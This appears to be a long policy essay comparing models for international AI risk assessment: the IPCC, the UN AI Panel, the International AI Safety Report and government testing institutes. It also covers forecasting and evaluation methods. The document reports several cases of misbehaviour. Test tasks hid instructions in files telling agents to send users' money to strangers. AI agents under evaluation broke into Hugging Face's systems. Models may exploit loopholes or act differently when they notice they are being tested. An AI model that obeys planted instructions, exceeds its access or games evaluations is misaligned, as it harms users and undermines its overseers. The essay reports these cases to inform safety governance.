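The authors send a first draft to outside specialists, then send a second draft, with a draft of the summary for policymakers, to both specialists and governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. The 2021 volume drew more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates and authors then go through the summary one sentence at a time until nobody objects. Delegates can get a sentence reworded or dropped, but the authors can refuse any wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters without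 editing them line by line.

IPCC authors also have to express uncertainty in fixed terms. They rate their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent.

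One sentence in the 2021 summary uses both scales. It states that it is "virtually certain" that hot extremes have become more frequent and more intense across most land regions since the 1950s, with "high confidence" that human-induced climate change is the main driver. The first phrase means the trend has a probability of at least 99 per cent. The second is a judgement about its cause, one step below the top of the confidence scale. A city planner who has never read a climate paper can tell from this that the trend is almost beyond doubt and that the explanation is well supported.

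### Where the UN Panel departs from it

| | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Bureau of scientists, from nominations | Secretary-General, from an open call, with appointment by the General Assembly |
| Writers | Hundreds, chosen afresh for each report | The same 40 members for three years |
| Outside review | Formal rounds with experts and governments | Informal consultation, if members want it |
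| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words and a list of evidence gaps |
| Timetable | Typically five to seven years | Yearly, with briefs in between |

Leaving out government approval saves a lot of time and prevents foreign ministries from striking out awkward sentences. But it also means that no government has accepted the UN Panel's findings, so a minister who dislikes one can say that it is the opinion of 40 people. By contrast, G7 governments had already accepted the IPCC figure that their leaders cited in 2022.

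The lack of scales for likelihood and confidence is harder to defend. Members write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but a reader cannot tell whether they mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in two. They also refer in one chapter to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, while in another they acknowledge that experts dispute whether recent cases amount to AI interference. If they had been required to give a confidence level for every major finding, they would probably have noticed the difference before publication.

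Elsewhere, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles uncertainty well. On jobs, it cites both an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young workers in exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including how far AI raises the risk of an intentionally created pandemic, whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy, and whether existing AI governance tools work. The IPCC's simpler labels for the strength and agreement of evidence would suit such questions, though probabilities might be falsely precise.

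### Geneva, New York and a deadline

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. The rest of the meeting covered AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights.

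The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarised the discussions and the points on which views were converging, but governments did not negotiate a response to the findings. Like a G7 chair's statement, the summary commits nobody. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed discussion among AI policy specialists later that month. Several were fairly positive, and some thought the Panel had helped to widen the UN's attention from building capacity to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate too abstract. The United States had sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

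The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's first comprehensive report is due that year. This time governments will have to negotiate, because the co-chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's current members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

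At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating risk, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

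The timing is plausible, since the New York meeting and the start of the Compact review both fall within the year. But a Secretary-General can only ask, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

### Slowness and dilution

Critics of a UN-led assessment usually object first that it is slow. Seventeen months passed between the promise of a panel and the appointment of its members. The panel then worked quickly, and by the start of July it had a report that covered the Mythos episode of April. The delay came from diplomacy that governments do not have to repeat every year.

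But even a quick report goes out of date. Its figures run through May, when the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, was 45 per cent. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although its model used tools, so the two figures are hard to compare exactly. The Panel intends to cover such changes in updates and thematic briefs. The topics it has named so far include the environment, child safety and governance instruments, so a government worried about cyberattacks may have to wait. This is one reason some researchers prefer two separate reports, a fast one by independent scientists and a broader one under the UN.

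A more serious worry is that the need for consensus weakens the report's warnings. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. She meant this as a strength, and it partly is. Experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all put their names to the statement that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, which makes it difficult to dismiss as one country's view. But officials who prepare for disasters also need to know what a well-informed minority fears. The Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, yet its disclaimer says only that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point, without identifying the points in dispute. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom asked them to agree on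 how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, which would answer much of this objection.

The breadth of the subject also leaves the Panel's 40 part-time experts less time for frontier AI models, because they cover jobs, crop forecasts and chatbots for children as well. In Geneva's preparatory consultations, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China has urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". These priorities are legitimate for countries with few computers and even fewer AI specialists.

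### Politics and the military exclusion

The Panel's critics can point to politics throughout its short history. The United States opposed the appointments. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who, according to the Ukrainian representative, had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. The co-chairs respond by avoiding recommendations. When a journalist asked at the launch why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and compromise the evidence. Ressa said this restraint makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

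That is plausible for the Philippines, and perhaps for China. The American government objected to the UN working on the subject at all, rather than to a particular recommendation, so more careful wording is unlikely to overcome its objection. The vote of 117 to 2 shows that other governments widely accept the Panel, but as with the Paris Call, wide support cannot make up for the absence of the American government.

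The resolution also confines the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. Diplomats tightened this limit during negotiations. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase described only the Global Digital Compact, but in the United Nations draft of 17 July it applied to the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel accordingly left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

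Supporters can reply that states would probably not have adopted the resolution without a vote if it had covered their armed forces, and that they already discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. Both points are fair, but they don't remove the difficulty. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The Panel could assess the danger if criminals used the flaw-finding model against a hospital, but not if an army did the same, because military use is outside its mandate.

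## The view that independent scientists should lead

Diplomats, not scientists, kept military uses out of the UN Panel's work. People who want independent scientists to lead expect similar exclusions wherever governments set the terms of an assessment. They want a small team with strong technical skills to do the assessment, choose its own wording, and publish at least once a year.

Their best argument is that independent scientists can update a report faster than governments can. Frontier AI models change within months, and a round of comments from governments can take weeks. Suppose a new test shows that the flaw-finding model also works on the software in hospital infusion pumps. A team of thirty writers can check the test, rewrite two paragraphs and publish them. If delegates from dozens of countries had to accept the paragraphs first, one delegate might ask for softer wording to protect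 a pump maker at home, and a newer model could be out before the others persuaded that delegate to drop the request.

The people who write an assessment also need the technical skill to tell a careful experiment from a careless one, because so much AI research skips peer review. A panel that must balance regions, genders and professions will usually have fewer places for people with that skill.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

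The International AI Safety Report is the closest existing example. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives its chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on its scope, writers, content and wording.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The nominees meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to get them to agree, and if that fails, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still object can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view, but they can't take a sentence out of the report. Nominees are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel.

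The writers may use work that no journal has reviewed if it is of high quality, and they should point out the limits of the evidence they cite. They should state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The procedures do not define "high quality", so the writers largely have to judge it themselves.

These rules formally covered only the first report. The second edition describes much the same arrangement, except that the whole writing team has discretion over the content, under the chair's leadership.

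A full edition takes about a year, so the team also publishes shorter "key updates". It published two between the editions of January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. A government that relied on the January edition therefore waited almost nine months for news about capabilities, which is quick for diplomacy but rather slow compared with the pace of AI companies.

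### The 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues published the second edition on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and more than 100 experts contributed. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so the newest was only about two months old at publication.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as job losses. They describe the evidence as uneven. Harms from AI-generated media and from software vulnerabilities are well documented, whereas the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new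 models in 2025 after being unable to rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary.

This edition also looks further ahead than its predecessor. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to much faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped forecast AI capabilities.

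Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of the advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The countries include China and every G7 member except the United States. The United States had supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

The refusal did not delay publication, which did not require every government to agree. The team also kept its access to American expertise. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Harvard helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. But the US government, which has the most authority over those companies, no longer supports the work and has also rejected the UN Panel.

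The report's future is unsettled. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term home, and it named Bengio chair for 2025 only. As of early December 2026, it had apparently announced neither a long-term home nor a third edition. If the report stays annual, the next edition would come out in the first weeks of the American G7 presidency.

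### The argument for two reports

In August 2024 the scientists' report existed only in an interim version, and the UN Panel was still a proposal. Pouget and colleagues, in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, argued that the world needed both. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments accept findings more readily when they have taken part in the work, so an assessment with worldwide influence has to include many countries.
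2. Those countries have different priorities, so the assessment also has to cover many subjects.
3. Each additional country and subject makes the work slower and less focused.
4. A rule that admits only peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous, but it excludes the newest results and much of what companies know.
5. Advanced AI changes so quickly that a slow or unfocused assessment of its risks would be of little use.

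They concluded that no single body can be fast, inclusive and rigorous at once. They therefore recommended that the UN run a broad assessment over several years, with its member states deeply involved, while independent scientists write a narrower report on advanced AI every year. The two teams could share advisers and hold joint events but should not merge.

The third premise now looks weaker than it did in 2024. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Panel, whose 40 members come from every region, still released a brief about the incident on 21 September. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it,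 and an environment that allowed it.

In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because the scientists meant a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and in this case people did stop the agents. Still, an official who wanted a current view in September would have done better with the UN's brief than with the scientists' yearly report.

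The Panel could move quickly because no government has to approve its texts. Pouget and colleagues had expected the UN to involve governments in the assessment itself, much as the IPCC does, but the UN created a second report by scientists instead. The speed of an assessment seems to depend more on who has to approve the wording than on whether it belongs to the UN. The UN's choice also means that nobody is producing the government-backed assessment that was half of Pouget and colleagues' plan.

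They suggested three possible hosts for the scientists' report. The network of government AI safety institutes would be a natural successor to Britain, but each institute answers to its own government. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of academies and scientific unions, is more independent but would probably need outside money. The OECD has staff who know AI policy well, but most countries are not members. More than two years later, none has taken over. The OECD contributed the scenarios, and Britain's institute still runs the secretariat with the Montréal research institute Mila.

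### One chair for both reports

Bengio, who founded Mila, chairs the scientists' report and co-chairs the UN Panel. This overlap makes it easier to divide the work. He and his colleagues narrowed the report's 2026 edition partly so that it would complement the Panel.

But an official who finds the same warning in both reports may count it as two independent opinions, even though the same person helped shape both reports. Mila says its other members also contributed to the Panel's preliminary report. The 2024 procedures for the scientists' report put no limit on the chair's other posts.

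Some of the criticism concerns Bengio's roles in Britain. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes a £720,000 contract that the British government planned to award to Mila without competition in 2025, citing Bengio's position as chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that there is no evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together. The UN Panel has faced similar questions. According to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported links between the Panel and donors who had financed the companies the Panel assessed.

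None of this proves that money changed a finding. But a process that relies so heavily on a chair's judgement needs someone else to examine the chair's interests, and publishing the result with each edition would take little effort.

Neutrality is a related difficulty. The report makes no policy recommendations, but its chair, Bengio, called for international agreements and shared standards at a session on the report in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Most people who know enough to chair such a report will have opinions about policy, but governments that dislike the chair's opinions may find it easier to dismiss the report.

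### Pooling experts' estimates

Even well-chosen experts with no conflicts of interest disagree. An assessment can describe the disagreement in words, or its chair can settle it. If the question has a numerical answer, the assessment can also combine the experts' estimates using a structured technique, such as the well-known Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing in the 1950s.

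Suppose five experts estimate the chance that, within a year, criminals using the flaw-finding model will shut down a hospital for at least a day. Each first writes down a number alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. Their answers are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent.

They then share their reasons anonymously. The expert who answered 5 points out that the makers of the file-transfer program have already fixed all forty flaws. The one who answered 70 used to run a hospital network, and explains that hospitals often take months to install such fixes. After reading this, the five estimate again and give 10, 20, 25, 35 and 60 per cent.

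The group's estimate is the median, the middle of the five numbers, which has risen from 20 to 25 per cent. One extreme answer has little effect on the median. If the highest estimate in the second round were 95 instead of 60, the average would rise from 30 to 37 per cent, but the median would stay at 25.

The group should also report the spread. The middle three answers ran from 10 to 40 per cent in the first round and from 20 to 35 per cent in the second. This narrowing is a good sign if the experts learned from each other but a bad one if they just wanted to agree, and their written reasons help a reader judge which happened. A hospital director deciding whether to pay for a backup system needs to know the estimate of 60 per cent, and the reason for it, as much as the median.

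The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this on a large scale in 2022. According to researcher Rose Hadshar, its tournament on catastrophic risks brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. They discussed the risks in four stages over four months and could earn rewards for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

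The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. A minister who consults a single adviser will therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that adviser is frank about their doubts.

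### How experts' forecasts have turned out

Pooling works best when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel out. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone guessed too low. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

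The table combines some of these results with forecasts reported by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) and in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics. The time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

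| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad in 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
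| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

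Todd thinks most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. That should reassure people who write assessments a little, since governments care about AI's effects at least as much as about its test scores.

Todd's comparison has limits. He chose the questions, included himself among the people he scored, and covered a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone with high expectations would have done well. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to talk up their products, but they see results before anyone else does, which may partly explain their better record.

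Todd also explains some of his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. They tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes, which suggests that an assessment team could improve by publishing its forecasts and checking them later.

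AI progress can quickly overtake a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, nearly matching the experts' forecast for December.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The most useful part of this answer for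 a minister is that the experts' uncertainty covers decades. Given the recent record, the early end of the range probably deserves more attention than ministers would naturally give it.

This forecasting record matters more for the International AI Safety Report's outlook to 2030 than for the rest of the report, most of which reviews existing evidence. Judging whether an experiment was sound is a different skill from predicting when a model will pass a test, so scientists who forecast poorly may still review evidence well.

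Forecasting is also becoming cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by a margin so small that it may have been chance. Combining all 274 programs gave much worse results than combining the best ten. This fits the argument for a small, skilled team, although the same may not hold for people.

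A secretariat could use such programs to update hundreds of estimates every week, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and ministers need those most. For example, they want to know how far the risk to hospitals would fall if they required developers to delay a release. They may also hesitate to rely on AI to estimate how dangerous AI is.

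### Scope, membership, tone and sources

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A government mainly worried about discrimination in welfare decisions will find little in it. The writers can reply that the UN Panel covers the broader concerns, and that covering fewer subjects lets them go deeper. This is a good answer as long as the Panel continues, but UN member states have yet to decide whether it will.

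The small number of countries is harder to defend. The advisory panel's membership is based on the guest list for the 2023 Bletchley summit, and only three of its 29 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that assessments need political legitimacy as well as scientific freedom, and that institutions without this balance lose authority. Supporters of the scientists' report can point out that nominees only advise, so a country without one loses only the chance to comment. That probably won't satisfy officials from countries that Britain did not invite. Adding nominees from more countries would help, and would slow the work only a little if the chair kept the final say.

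An appendix to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records the concern of Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, that the text was "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would therefore have less influence on policymakers. He also asked for more on human rights assessments and on AI's effects on education and democracy.

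The writers could answer that a report about risks is bound to be gloomier than one about AI in general, and the 2026 edition acknowledges the benefits near the start of its summary. Seoighe's point about influence is still reasonable, because officials who see no way to reduce a risk may stop reading. The procedure worked well here because the chair did not have to change the text, readers could see that someone disagreed and why, and Seoighe was still on the panel for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

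The most serious limitation is that the writers depend on existing research. They can explain what a published test of the flaw-finding model means, and company reviewers can correct their mistakes, but the procedures don't give the writers the right to see unpublished results or test the model themselves. If the company keeps the forty flaws secret, even an excellent team of scientists will be unable to assess them.

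## The view that government testing institutes should lead

If a company keeps the forty flaws secret, a government's own testers can still find some of them by running the model on the same software. People who want government testing institutes to lead think that reading papers is not enough, because a paper usually describes an older model and covers the questions its writers chose. A tester who sees a model break into a file-transfer program can test the same model on infusion pumps that afternoon.

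Institute staff can also test a model before it is released, when the developer can still add a safeguard or hold it back until hospitals have installed software fixes. Because government employees can hold security clearances, companies and intelligence agencies can show them results that would be dangerous to publish.

Supporters also want institutes to compare results across borders. A minister in Rome may not trust an American company's test of its own product, or even an American institute's. If testers in Japan, Britain and Kenya used the same method and got the same result, the minister would have much less reason to doubt it.

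### The British, American and Japanese institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get around the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all let them examine models before release. The institute also publishes Inspect, free software that other testers can use to run evaluations.

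The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year its staff and their British colleagues jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that they were behind American models in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but Chinese officials could reasonably question whether a rival government was the best judge.

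Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a government agency for information technology. It has mostly published guidance, such as what to evaluate and how to deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. It has a much smaller public record of testing unreleased models than the other two institutes.

### The International Network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they said they hoped to start a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety.

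A year later, in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noticed that the new name left out "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

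The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, so the change probably signalled that governments now preferred to justify testing as a way to build trust and encourage adoption. It also narrowed what the members promised to do together, with the focus now on how to measure a model, which is easier to agree on than whether it is safe enough.

The narrower task may have helped keep the United States involved. Its government rejected the UN Panel and declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, but the country remains a member of the Network. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which the American government also announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

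In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul and completed their first best practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they will next work on further guidance, especially for testing AI agents. In late 2026 the G7's digital ministers wanted the Network involved in their talks on comparing risk frameworks, but its agreed guidance did not yet cover the systems that worried them most.

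### Three joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test before its launch meeting. American, British and Singaporean testers led the test, which covered one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the test as a proof of concept.

The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with participants from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

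The third test, in July 2025, was the most ambitious because it tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on cybersecurity. The same nine members took part as in the second test, so the United States, which had helped lead the first, was absent from the second and third tests.

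For the fraud and leakage strand, the testers collected 158 tasks, half on each risk. They adapted most from public English datasets and translated the tasks into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Japanese. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained traps, such as a list of tweets to post, one of which included a password.

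Two models acted as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged what they did, and human annotators judged it as well. Seah and colleagues were more interested in how to run such a test than in the agents' scores, and they learned a good deal about method:

- Many existing test questions were written for chatbots, so the testers had to change "write instructions to do this" into "do this" and supply tools for doing it.
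- Some of the original tests used a language model to imitate the tools. It gave different answers each time, so the testers wrote fixed tools by hand.
- Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the testers had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language.

The results also depended heavily on how a pass was defined. A refusal counted as a pass on a malicious task but as a failure on a harmless one. An agent that refused everything would therefore look perfectly safe in a test with only malicious tasks and much worse in this one.

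The testers also measured how often an AI judge and a human disagreed about whether the agent had passed, since their overall scores can match even when they disagree on many cases. Suppose each passes 80 of 100 responses, but the AI judge passes ten that the human fails and fails ten that the human passes. Their scores are identical, yet they disagree on a fifth of the responses. Disagreement can be worse in languages other than English, since one of the two AI judges supported only English, according to its developer.

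People can also disagree about what safe behaviour is. A German and an American, for example, might have different views on whether an assistant should forward a colleague's home address. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, a follow-up exercise by Singapore AISI, used more realistic tasks partly because automated and human assessments of a task and its context had differed.

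Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests in the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah and colleagues separately examined the effects of varying the prompts and of bugs in the simulated computers, either of which can change a score even if the model stays the same.

### How one model gets two scores

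Suppose institutes in two countries test the flaw-finding model on the same 100 programs, each containing one known flaw. The first institute gives the model a short prompt, no tools and one attempt per program, and the model finds 20 per cent of the flaws.

The second institute writes a more detailed prompt and adds a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Together these double the model's chance of finding the flaw in one attempt, to 40 per cent. The institute also allows five attempts per program and counts the flaw as found if any of them succeeds. If the programs are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent, so the institute reports a score of 92 per cent.

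| | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no tools | 20% | 67% |
| Detailed prompt and debugger | 40% | 92% |

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its score after *k* attempts, which testers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. But some programs are harder than others. If the model finds the same 20 of 100 flaws every time, its score after five attempts is still 20 per cent. So the two institutes can't convert one score into the other with a formula, and one of them would have to run the test again.

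Suppose G7 ministers want to declare that frontier AI models can find most of the flaws in common software. The two institutes tested the same model, but one result supports that claim and the other contradicts it. If one institute had tested an American model and the other a Chinese model of equal skill, the ministers might have concluded that one model was more than four times as dangerous as the other. A government that disliked the declaration could challenge it just by pointing to the difference in method.

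Both scores are correct. Criminals can try as often as they like, so the score from five attempts is a better guide to misuse. A hospital security team that wants to rely on the model every day should care more about the first attempt. The institutes have to agree on the claim they want to test before they can agree on the settings.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It recommends that testers always grade answers by the same criteria, but it gives them more freedom in how they obtain the answers. To learn what a model can do, testers may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one can make another look weak. They should then record the prompts, the number of attempts, how much reasoning they allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, since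 its performance can vary between servers.

Testers who keep improving a prompt can also get a misleading score, because the final version may suit only the questions they practised on. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. The smaller final test makes that score less precise. If the institutes kept 25 of their 100 programs for the final test and the model found five flaws, its score would be 20 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent margin of error would run from about 9 to 39 per cent. A diplomatic text that quoted only the 20 per cent would make the result seem more certain than it was.

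Even with agreed settings, models can exploit loopholes or behave differently when they notice they are being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

The guidance also covers only automated tests of models, mostly tests of their capabilities. It excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices would still be useful for testing the flaw-finding model, but ministers will need the most help interpreting the results.

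### The dispute over perplexity

A measure that needed no prompts, tools or repeated attempts would avoid much of this trouble. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss.

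OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that its logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A government that followed only public test scores would not have seen this directly.

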